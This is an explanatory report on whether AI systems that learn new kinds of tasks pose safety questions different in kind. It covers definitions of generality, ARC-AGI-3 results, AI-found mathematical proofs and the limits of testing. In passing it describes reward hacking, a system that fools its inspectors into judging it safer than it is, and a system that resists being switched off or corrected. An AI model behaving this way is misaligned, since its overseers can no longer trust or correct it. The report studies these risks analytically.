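# Whether general-purpose learning in AI would raise new kinds of safety questions

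## The claim and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems vary in how many kinds of work they can do and in whether they can learn new kinds. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess better than the people who wrote it, but it could do nothing else. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that it could not even play checkers. By contrast, an employer could assign a system that learns new kinds of work to any job, as they might a capable recruit. The system might start out knowing nothing about running a warehouse, then read the manuals, try things, make mistakes, and run the warehouse well by the end of the month. The employer could then move it to the legal department, where it would learn the work in the same way.

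Deep Blue is a narrow system, one that is competent in only one domain or a few. The imagined recruit has general-purpose learning, the ability to learn many unrelated kinds of task, including ones its designers did not prepare it for. Some researchers argue that such a system would raise safety questions that differ in kind from those engineers already face with chess programs, X-ray readers and chatbots. The opposing view is that the questions would be harder forms of the familiar ones. The answer matters for planning because developers can keep improving familiar testing methods if those can be extended to cover such a system, but otherwise someone has to find replacements before the system is in use.

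### How current systems learn and how they go wrong

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Training adjusts these weights. The network receives an example, a program scores the output, and an algorithm shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have raised the score. After enough repetitions the network does the task, though nobody has written down how. Steinhardt (2015) complained in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* that models with hundreds of thousands of weights were already opaque to the people who built them. The largest networks now have many billions of weights.

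Developers once trained a separate network for each job. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how language models made this less necessary. Developers train one network to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and users then steer it with a prompt, a written description of the task. GPT-3, an early model of this type from OpenAI, could add numbers, summarise articles and write poems without any change to its weights. The weights normally stop changing once a developer releases a system to users, so the public uses the same network that the testers examined.

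What a network learns fits the data it was trained on, and may fit other data badly. Steinhardt cites a program for picking out names in text that was 92% accurate on one collection of documents and 58% accurate on another that looked much the same. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it is used in now.

A second common fault comes from the measure used to score a system. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark repeat a textbook example in their 2015 *AI Magazine* research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. If a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, its best course is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. This pattern is called reward hacking when a system in training scores well on a measure without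 doing what its developers meant the measure to capture. The vacuum cleaner can be fixed by scoring the cleanliness of the floor instead, but this is simple only because someone can say in a few words what a good result looks like.

The vacuum cleaner is also a simple agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to achieve an aim. A language model that answers one question and stops is hardly an agent, but it becomes one when given a browser, a bank card and an instruction to book a holiday. A machine's aim is the outcome its actions reliably push towards, from different starting points and around different obstacles. The word doesn't imply that the machine has wishes or feelings. Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what its developers or users intend.

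Assurance is the evidence and reasoning used to judge a system safe enough to use. In its strictest form it is a proof, which Russell and colleagues describe in general terms as showing that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A system with a valid proof can still be unsafe if the assumptions φ are false where it ends up working, as can happen under distribution shift, or if the requirements ψ are the wrong ones, as with the vacuum cleaner. Most real assurance is much looser and consists largely of test results, but it has the same two weaknesses.

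### A short history of the claim

Worry about machines that learn is as old as the field. In 1951 Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and at some stage "take control", as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) described machines designing better machines. He left open whether Utopia or extermination would follow, and thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

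Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), came six years later. He held that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and guessed that it would run on vast artificial neural circuitry. In the passage that Burden and colleagues reprint, he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument depends on the machine's breadth, because a machine that surpassed people at everything except designing machines would not start the sequence.

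The claim in its present form dates from the early 2010s. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that the safety problems of a single-domain system are fairly easy to foresee, whereas a system that operates in many contexts nobody could predict poses "a qualitatively different class of problem". They called such a system an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that other writers often use to imply human-level ability as well as breadth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, went further in August 2014 and described AGI as "a fundamentally new kind of safety challenge", though in the same essay it also called AGI an extreme case of many ordinary safety challenges.

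Research agendas soon divided along this line. Russell and colleagues separated short-term from long-term priorities, and their long-term section starts from systems that "learn from experience with human-like breadth". In the same year Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, sorted the problems into "ordinary" and "extraordinary" engineering. The next year Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, brought the two sides closer by listing five practical problems, including reward hacking and distribution shift, that researchers could study on existing systems. In the paper's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah expected these problems to matter more "as we apply AI in more general circumstances". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, later objected to the division itself, arguing that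 it conflates four separate dimensions on which research priorities differ.

The question came back in 2025 and 2026 as a debate about continual learning, in which a system's experiences after release have a lasting effect on its behaviour. In a conference keynote, the researcher Stephanie Chan pointed out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, unchanging model. Chan (2025) warned in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that these techniques do not suit models that change. Chan returned to the theme at the machine learning conference ICML with *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*. A six-post series from 2026, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, examines the consequences for agents built on large language models (LLMs).

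### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets out the whole argument in one place, and they disagree on parts of it. The version below is a reconstruction from their writings.

1. General-purpose learning differs from a large stock of skills, and an AI system could have it.
2. A system that has it will act in situations that its designers could not list.
3. Nobody can therefore show its safety case by case, so assurance must rest on what the system aims at.
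4. Those aims may not hold as the system learns.
5. The system's failures could be wide and hard to reverse.

The conclusion is that such a system poses safety questions that present systems do not.

Premise 1 makes two claims. The first distinguishes having a fixed set of skills from being able to learn new ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human who watches them can learn to do both. The distinction matters for safety because testers can eventually check every skill in a fixed set, but there is no such list to check for an ability to learn new skills. The second claim is about what is possible, and it sets no date. Russell and colleagues thought that a chance of success too large to neglect was enough to justify early research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

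A general learner that never left one warehouse would meet few surprises, so general ability alone does not expose a system to many new situations. MIRI argues that a system useful almost anywhere gives its users a reason to put it to work in more and more places, and that each new use widens the range of situations it meets. The system would also create some of the novelty itself, because each thing it learns adds to what it can try next.

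Much of the argument depends on the "therefore" in premise 3. Engineers test a product by describing the conditions it will face, trying it in a sample of them, and inferring how it will do in the rest. Without a description of the conditions, they have nothing to sample from. On this view, they would then need some other reason to expect the system to behave well in any conditions, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky find that reason in what the system is trying to do. The inference assumes that no third kind of assurance is available, but limits on what the system can do, for instance, might protect people whatever its aims.

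If a system's aims were known and fixed, premise 3 would describe a hard engineering problem with a recognisable solution. Premise 4 denies that they are fixed. Steinhardt gives one reason for doubt, which is that the world corrects mistaken beliefs more readily than mistaken values. If a system learns something false, its predictions will fail, but it can learn to pursue the wrong thing without anything going wrong from its own standpoint. Learning after release gives another reason for doubt, because experience that no developer has selected shapes the system. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the 2026 series, describes three ways aims might change during that learning.

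Premise 5 is about stakes. A system that selects whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, and Russell and colleagues observe that this includes an attempt by its operators to switch it off or give it other work. If a system resists correction, its errors could spread further than errors people can halt. How far an error must spread to count is a matter of choice. Steinhardt considered only harms that could materially affect a large fraction of the earth's population, but the premise as stated sets a lower threshold.

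The first four premises build on one another in order, so a flaw in any of them weakens what follows. The fifth is independent of them. Someone could accept that a general learner's failures would be hard to reverse but think ordinary testing would find most of them in time, or think testing would miss them but the damage would usually be small.

### Three senses of "new in kind"

The conclusion is only as clear as the idea of a new kind of question, which the works above define only loosely. MIRI could call AGI both a fundamentally new challenge and an extreme case of old ones without contradicting itself, because the two descriptions use different standards of novelty. This report distinguishes three such standards of its own, which none of the works above proposes.

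By the most demanding standard, a question is new in kind if it concerns a type of failure that earlier systems could not have produced. MIRI's candidate is a system that models its inspectors as part of its environment and picks actions that make it look safer to them than it is. Neither a bridge nor Deep Blue can do that. To show that a question is new in this sense, one has to show that the failure has no real counterpart in systems people already use.

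Under a weaker standard, a safety question counts as new if it involves **a known failure that existing assurance cannot catch**. Distribution shift is an old problem, and narrow systems can be routinely tested for it. Before a hospital adopts an X-ray reader that learned from another hospital's images, staff can try it on a few hundred of their own and count the errors. This test requires knowing where the system will be used next, so it isn't available when nobody can say what situations a system will meet. To meet the standard, the method itself must fail, rather than just need a larger testing budget.

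The remaining standard is **a known failure whose results nobody can undo**. Reward hacking in a vacuum cleaner wastes an afternoon, and the owner changes the instruction. The same mismatch between measure and purpose in a system that controls a region's water supply might do its damage before anyone noticed. Engineers might understand the fault, and might even have had a test for it, but they would lose the cycle of failure, diagnosis and repair that most technologies have relied on to become safe.

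One failure can meet more than one of these standards. Premises 2 and 3 concern what existing assurance can catch, and premise 5 concerns what people can undo. Premise 4 could support either of the first two standards, depending on whether a change of aims in a learning system is unprecedented or a familiar fault that has become harder to see. A fault that only becomes more frequent or more expensive, while the usual tests still find it and the usual repairs still work, is a difference of degree and meets none of the standards.

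## What general-purpose learning is, and how far present systems have it

The first premise depends on the word "general", which researchers use for three different abilities: broad competence, quick acquisition of new skills, and open-ended learning, which builds on its own results without limit. A pocket translator that covers two hundred languages has broad competence, but it can do nothing with a language its makers left out. A good field linguist knows fewer languages but acquires new skills quickly, and can pick up a new language by living among its speakers for a few months. Mathematicians are engaged in open-ended learning. They have gone on improving for centuries with no outside teacher, because each theorem they prove helps them prove others.

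General-purpose learning is the linguist's ability to learn, extended to unrelated kinds of task. Systems can have it to different degrees, depending partly on how fast they learn. A system that needs ten million attempts to master a task can learn it only where that many attempts are practical and harmless, so it could learn a video game but not surgery.

### Legg and Hutter's measure of breadth

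Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define machine intelligence without listing any tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they described it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the description into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

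- π is the agent, treated as a rule that picks the next action from everything it has seen and done so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
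- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on some chosen reference computer.
- Σ means that the terms for all the environments are added up, and Υ(π) is the resulting score.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of K(μ), so simple environments count for most of the score. Without a weighting like this, the sum over infinitely many environments could be infinite.

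In a world with only three environments, for example, a specialist might earn full reward in the simplest one and none in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | K in bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

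The generalist wins narrowly. If a different reference computer needed three bits for environment B instead of two, the weights would become 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125, the generalist's score would fall to 0.45, and the specialist would win, even though neither agent had changed. If the new computer instead needed three bits for A and one for C, the specialist's score would drop to 0.125 and the generalist's would stay at 0.525.

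This dependence remains in the full theory. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a perverse choice of reference computer can put a very simple agent close to the top of the scale and Hutter's own ideal agent close to the bottom. No program can calculate K in general, so the measure is a definition, not a practical test.

This measure has a further limitation for premise 1, because the score depends only on how much reward an agent gets, not on how it became able to get it. No finite set of skills covers infinitely many environments, but the simplest few carry most of the weight, so a system that already knew how to do well in those would score well without learning anything.

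### Chollet and Ngo on learning new tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across some range of tasks. A system scores higher if the tasks are further from what it already knows, and lower if it needed more built-in knowledge or practice. If two students get the same mark in an exam, one after a week with the textbook and the other after two years of coaching on past papers, the first scores far higher on Chollet's measure.

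Chollet also distinguished tasks that are new only to the system from tasks that are new to its developers too. A chess program meets new positions in almost every game, but its programmers knew it would play chess and could prepare it for that. The safety argument is about the second kind, tasks that the developers did not foresee.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo drew a similar distinction between two ways of building capable systems in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). In the task-based approach, developers train a system separately for each job. He compared this to electricity, which is useful nearly everywhere but needs an appliance designed for each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system handles a new job with little or no training on it by using what it learned elsewhere, as people do. Ngo expected the task-based approach to do well where data is plentiful.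 It is much less suited to a job such as running a company, where decisions may take years to show results and nobody can practise the job a million times. If he is right, developers who want to automate such jobs have a commercial reason to build general-purpose learners.

### Three ingredients of open-ended learning

Neither definition requires a system to go beyond what its teachers know, but open-ended learning does. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) describes how such learning works, using the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data.

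Byrnes traces this kind of progress to three ingredients: generation of new ideas or variants, selection of the ones that work, and open-ended accumulation, in which new ideas build on the old ones that survived. Evolution by natural selection and science both have all three. He thinks what matters for AGI is being able to work out how to do something it doesn't yet know how to do, and that people are wrong to think of AGI as knowing how to do many things.

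Selection can rely on new outside evidence, such as an experiment, a market, or a program that checks proofs. It can also rely on inner judgement of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else one knows. Most human progress uses both, while natural selection uses only outside evidence. Mathematicians built most of their subject on inner judgement, long before proof-checking programs existed, and Byrnes adds that their judgement improves with practice.

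The split matters because outside evidence is easy to get and perfectly reliable in only a few fields. A computer can check at once who has won a game of chess, but not whether a business strategy, a legal argument or a theory in economics is any good. A system that depended on instant, perfect checking would therefore be open-ended only in those few fields.

Quintin Pope, another writer on AI safety, puts more weight on outside evidence. In the passage that Byrnes quotes, Pope accepts that an AI system could improve very fast by seeking out new training data, for instance by running rapid cycles of biology experiments. On that view, an observer could follow a system's progress by counting the experiments it has run. Byrnes calls this "complete nonsense". He argues that evidence is not enough, because it takes judgement to decide which experiment to run and what the result means. He points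 out that some scientists have made far more lasting progress per measurement than others, and that useful results often go unnoticed in existing papers.

Byrnes also raises an objection to his own view. People may lack the ability too, since the fields where they have to rely on inner judgement, such as moral philosophy and military strategy, have made the least progress in the last fifty years. He thinks this objection is partly true but much too strong. Even this partial concession lowers the human standard against which an AI system's judgement has to be compared.

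### AlphaZero as a hard case

DeepMind's AlphaZero is difficult to classify by any of these definitions. In *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (2018), David Silver and colleagues gave one learning algorithm the rules of each game, with no examples of human play. It played against itself, adjusted its weights according to who won, and beat the strongest existing programs in all three games. They trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess could not play Go.

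Alexander (2021), in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, uses a chess program to argue that the line between narrow and general AI is misleading if taken too seriously. The trained program is narrow, but the algorithm that produced it can learn a whole class of board games. That algorithm could still never learn to design a rocket, because rocket design isn't a game that a program can play against itself millions of times. Alexander expects algorithms to broaden gradually, from learning one game to learning any game, then skills such as writing, and eventually whole careers. As an early step, he cites a 2021 DeepMind agent that trained in a simulated world full of varied games and then played hide-and-seek and capture-the-flag passably on its first attempt, though nobody had taught it either.

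AlphaZero also has all of Byrnes's ingredients within a single game. It generates moves, the result of the game selects among them, and the weights accumulate what worked. Its judgement comes from a built-in simulator that applies the rules and detects checkmate without error. A system can therefore have a great deal of either open-ended learning or generality and little of the other.

It also matters whether a system learns before or after release. AlphaZero's engineers ran the learning algorithm in the laboratory, chose what it would learn, and could examine the finished player before anyone used it. A language model that works out a new task from a prompt does some of its learning after release, while someone is using it. Premise 1 requires learning after release, which AlphaZero did not do.

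### The objection that no intelligence is general

Some researchers deny that a general learner is possible. The mathematical form of their objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show, roughly, that any two methods do equally well when their results are averaged over all possible problems. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997).

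Strings of three binary digits show why. Suppose a learner has seen 1, 1 and has to guess the next digit. Of the eight possible strings, two begin that way, 111 and 110. The rule "repeat the last digit" gets the first right and the second wrong, and the rule "switch" does the reverse. The same is true for every other beginning, so over all eight strings both rules are right half the time. No other rule can do better, because each beginning is followed by 1 in one string and by 0 in another.

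Chollet drew on these theorems in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) to argue that intelligence is always specialised for some range of problems. Yudkowsky replied that year in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* that the theorems average over vast numbers of worlds with no order, whereas the real world is full of regularities. Human brains evolved among people who made stone tools, and the same brains later got people to the Moon. Byrnes describes the three ingredients in Yudkowsky's position as working in any "orderly universe". Legg and Hutter's weights build in the same assumption, since an environment with no pattern needs a long program and therefore gets almost no weight.

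Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general because people can't imagine the problems they are unable to solve. One of his examples is the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If someone scrambled the fibres at random, the signal would carry the same information, but the brain would struggle to learn to see with it, because it relies on neighbouring fibres to carry signals from neighbouring points in the image. In a public exchange in December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal system would solve every possible problem well, while a general one only has to be able, given enough time and memory, to learn a very wide range of the problems that actually come up. LeCun answered that the disagreement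 was largely about vocabulary.

That seems right for premise 1. The theorems and the optic nerve both show that calling a learner general requires specifying a range of problems, and for safety the natural range is the work people might give a system. A learner that could take on most of that work would meet tasks nobody had listed, even if it failed on scrambled optic nerves. LeCun's point does affect how to read the evidence, because people may find a test easy thanks to knowledge they were born with.

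### How AI systems handle unfamiliar games

The most direct public test of fast skill acquisition is ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Chollet, released in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting, and then plan a way to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games assume only very basic knowledge and that people can solve all of them. ARC Prize notes elsewhere that the games used for scoring are hidden so that systems can't memorise them.

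The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a capable human needed by the number the system needed, then squaring the result. A system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%, and one that takes 20 gets 25%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time, and no level can score above 100%. This scoring method is close to Chollet's definition, because a system that eventually wins by trying everything gets almost nothing.

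At launch, the leading models scored close to zero. The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize's paper, as revised in April, gave the best score among the March models as 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation then studied 160 runs by two newer models, which also scored below 1%. One recurring mistake was to take an unfamiliar game for a familiar one. We would expect this from a system that has many skills but little ability to learn new ones.

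The scores then rose quickly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, up from the previous record of 7.8%. On 3 September ARC Prize gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another. A system that finished every level with about a quarter more actions than the human baseline would score roughly 63%. ARC Prize also observed Astra writing down each game's rules as logical statements, in its own shorthand, and using them to plan.

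The two setups differ in their harness, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The provider's harness kept Astra's internal working from one move to the next, condensing the record when it grew long.

Memory mattered most when the model reasoned less. On the medium setting, Astra scored 38.6% in the standard harness and 98.4% in the provider's. The standard run also cost more than twice as much because the model needed more moves. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) cites the score gap as a reason to credit the harness with the near-perfect result.

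This seems only partly right, judging by the results of an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same two kinds of help. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts its overall score at 38.3%, against 7.8% in the official harness, though the "tripled" in OpenAI's title implies a higher starting point. OpenAI ran the test itself, so the comparison with Astra is rough, but Sol had similar memory and still scored about 60 points lower, a difference the harness cannot account for.

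The score from the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the score from the provider's harness may be more informative for the safety argument, because people use whole systems, including their memory. According to The Decoder, Chollet thinks a harness custom-made for the benchmark should not be allowed, but general settings available to every customer are fair.

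Later results follow the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a December report for the small technology site Paktechstan, gives figures for three newer models.

| Model | Month of report, 2026 | ARC Prize's official or standard harness | With the provider's memory settings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – | The Decoder |
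| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

These numbers are uncertain evidence of general-purpose learning. The individual games are hidden, but the format has been public since March, and developers could have trained models on thousands of similar puzzles. In Chollet's terms, the system would then be playing games new to it but of a kind familiar to its developers.

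There is some evidence that this happened. The Decoder describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games kept by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less in these games than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on puzzles of this type, although his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

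Specialised systems give another reason for caution, because much of the generality behind the following results came from the engineers. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports the company's own result on the first test in the series, which uses still images of coloured grids. A tiny network, which is not a general learner, solved roughly 76% of the public tasks after about four hours of training from scratch on that test's data. On ARC-AGI-3 itself, Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won a separate competition with 72.56%, using a system built for the purpose. The Decoder reported at the launch that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness that people had written by hand for one game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

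The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is still real. The March models had broad competence but could hardly begin these games. The September model learned games it had not seen, and ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The evidence for fast learning is good in small, rule-governed worlds that give a clear signal of success. It is much weaker for a new job in a warehouse or a legal department, where some of the rules are unwritten and a mistake may take months to show.

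### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems can show whether a system goes beyond what people already know, which games with a known solution can't. In January 2025 Byrnes wrote that no AI system had yet autonomously proved a long-standing conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) describes how quickly that changed. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known question, posed by Paul Erdős, about distances between points. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium problems that carry a million-dollar prize. A month later it released 706 significant results at once, by the newsletter's count.

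On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a small program can check that each step of a proof follows from the ones before.

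*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes an independent check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, separately written checker also found no errors. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean's developers declared "full confidence" in the proof. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. People can check the proof much better than they can understand it. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, still relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it does not prove outright.

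It is harder to say how much of the discovery belongs to Claude. Alpöge says that he chose the simpler setting where the work began and pointed out the analogy to follow, and that Claude then moved well ahead of him in areas where he was not an expert. Claude therefore worked with a specialist who had wanted to solve this problem since childhood. This falls short of open-ended learning without human input, though the human contribution was smaller than in any comparable result from two years earlier.

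### Whether released models still lack the full set

Byrnes claimed in January 2025 that publicly available models did not have generation, selection and accumulation together "to any significant degree". He did not dispute that they had generation and some judgement, but he argued that their selection did not accumulate. A person who notices that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and a scientific community can take a refuted idea out of its textbooks. A released model could discard an idea only within its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at one time.

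The mathematics weakens that claim. In a long proof project, results accumulate in files outside the model's weights, and later steps build on earlier ones that a checker has accepted. Sernau's much shorter version shows a model and its users revising and improving such a store of results. On a smaller scale, the memory settings used with Astra carry what the model has worked out in one part of a game into the next. The weights stayed fixed in all these cases, so a fresh copy of the model without those files or notes would have no record of this work. Lasting change to the model itself would require continual learning.

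The evidence is least clear on selection. Lean provides the outside evidence that Byrnes had in mind, instantly and with almost no risk of error, but it can only confirm that a step is valid, not show which of the countless valid steps is worth taking. A proof of this length would be very hard to find without some sense of which routes were promising. Part of that sense came from Alpöge and part, on his account, came from Claude. Alternatively, the models may succeed by searching through a very large number of possibilities. The ARC Prize team comes close to this explanation in Faisal's report, where it describes models working exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them.

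Even on the more generous reading, the judgement may not apply to other subjects. Developers trained reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, and Byrnes had heard that an early one improved in science but got slightly worse at poetry. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding. Byrnes's claim is out of date for mathematics, because released models, working with people, now show all three ingredients to a significant degree. It may still hold for law, business and military strategy. People left alone for a month can improve their ideas in these fields even though no program can check them, and neither the games nor the proofs test whether AI can do the same.

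## Safety in situations nobody listed in advance

If a system can learn new kinds of work, people will use it in situations its developers never considered. Bostrom and Yudkowsky made the best-known argument about how this affects safety engineering, using examples that start with things whose behaviour is easy to foresee.

### Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument

In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example, an observer who knows whether a bee or a beaver is at work can roughly predict what it will build, but can predict much less from knowing that the builder is a person.

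The designers of a toaster or a nuclear reactor have to think of an event before they can design for it. A toaster's designer imagines what the heating element will do to bread and builds the toaster to suit. The toaster itself has no goal of making toast, so a cloth put in it may catch fire. A nuclear reactor is far more complicated, but its engineers work the same way. They imagine failing valves, failing computers and an overheating core, and design the plant so that none of these ends in catastrophe.

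Deep Blue does not fit this pattern, even though it is a narrow system. Its programmers could not store a good move for every position, because there are far too many. A table of moves they had chosen would also have played no better than they did, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. They therefore gave up predicting individual moves, but they could still predict that the moves would tend to lead to a won game. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a non-local criterion, because it concerns the outcome of a long series of actions rather than any one action.

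They then apply the same reasoning to a system that works in thousands of contexts. Nobody could list all its good actions, just as nobody could list everything people do to feed themselves. Engineers would have to specify good behaviour by its results, for instance as actions whose consequences do not harm people. Such a specification works only for a system that, unlike a toaster, predicts the consequences of its actions before choosing one.

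The resulting assurance would sound strange. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who promises that an aeroplane's design is very safe but has no idea how it will fly, or whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. Inspecting a general system might confirm that it was searching for solutions people would call ethical, without showing which solution it would find. They add that such a promise can be trusted only if it comes from a procedure that never declares an unsafe system safe.

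They reach three conclusions:

- The system's particular actions may be unpredictable even if its programmers do everything right, although its safety may still be predictable.
- Verifying its safety becomes harder, because engineers must verify what the system is trying to do and can't check its behaviour in every context.
- Engineers have to treat ethical reasoning as something to design.

The argument depends mostly on the second conclusion, that safety has to be judged by the system's aims because nobody can list all of its behaviour in advance. Bostrom and Yudkowsky support this by saying it is "hard to see what other guarantee" there could be.

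Deep Blue's programmers were confident it would win because of its aim, which the rules of chess define exactly. Its limits were the reason to be confident it would not hurt anyone. It could only choose chess moves, so Kasparov would have been just as safe if a programming error had made it try to lose.

### What a clean test record can show

The usual alternative to checking a system's aims is to test its behaviour. Suppose a system gets through 3,000 test situations without failing. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and at any higher failure rate the chance would be lower. The testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the system fails in at most about 1 in 1,000 situations. They would need about 4,600 tests without a failure to claim the same with 99% confidence.

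This claim covers only situations like the ones they tested. Suppose that 5% of the situations in real use are of a kind that the tests left out. The results are then compatible with a system that fails in every one of them, so the guaranteed bound for real use is:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051

That is about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the figure from the tests. More tests of the same kind hardly help.

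| Share of real situations of an untested kind | Bound after 3,000 clean tests | Bound after 3 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

The real failure rate could be far below the 5.1% worst case. If engineers had good reason to think the system fails in at most 1 in 100 of the untested situations, the worst case would fall to about 0.15%. The tests can't provide that reason, so it has to come from other knowledge of the system.

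Even the figure for the tested situations depends on several assumptions. One is that failures are independent and equally likely in each test, which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) describe as a common model in *Bootstrapping confidence*. Another is that testers can recognise a failure. They can if a car hits a wall, but a bad business decision may look good for years. The tested software must also be the same version that people will use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets this condition for driverless cars, and a system that learns after release would break it.

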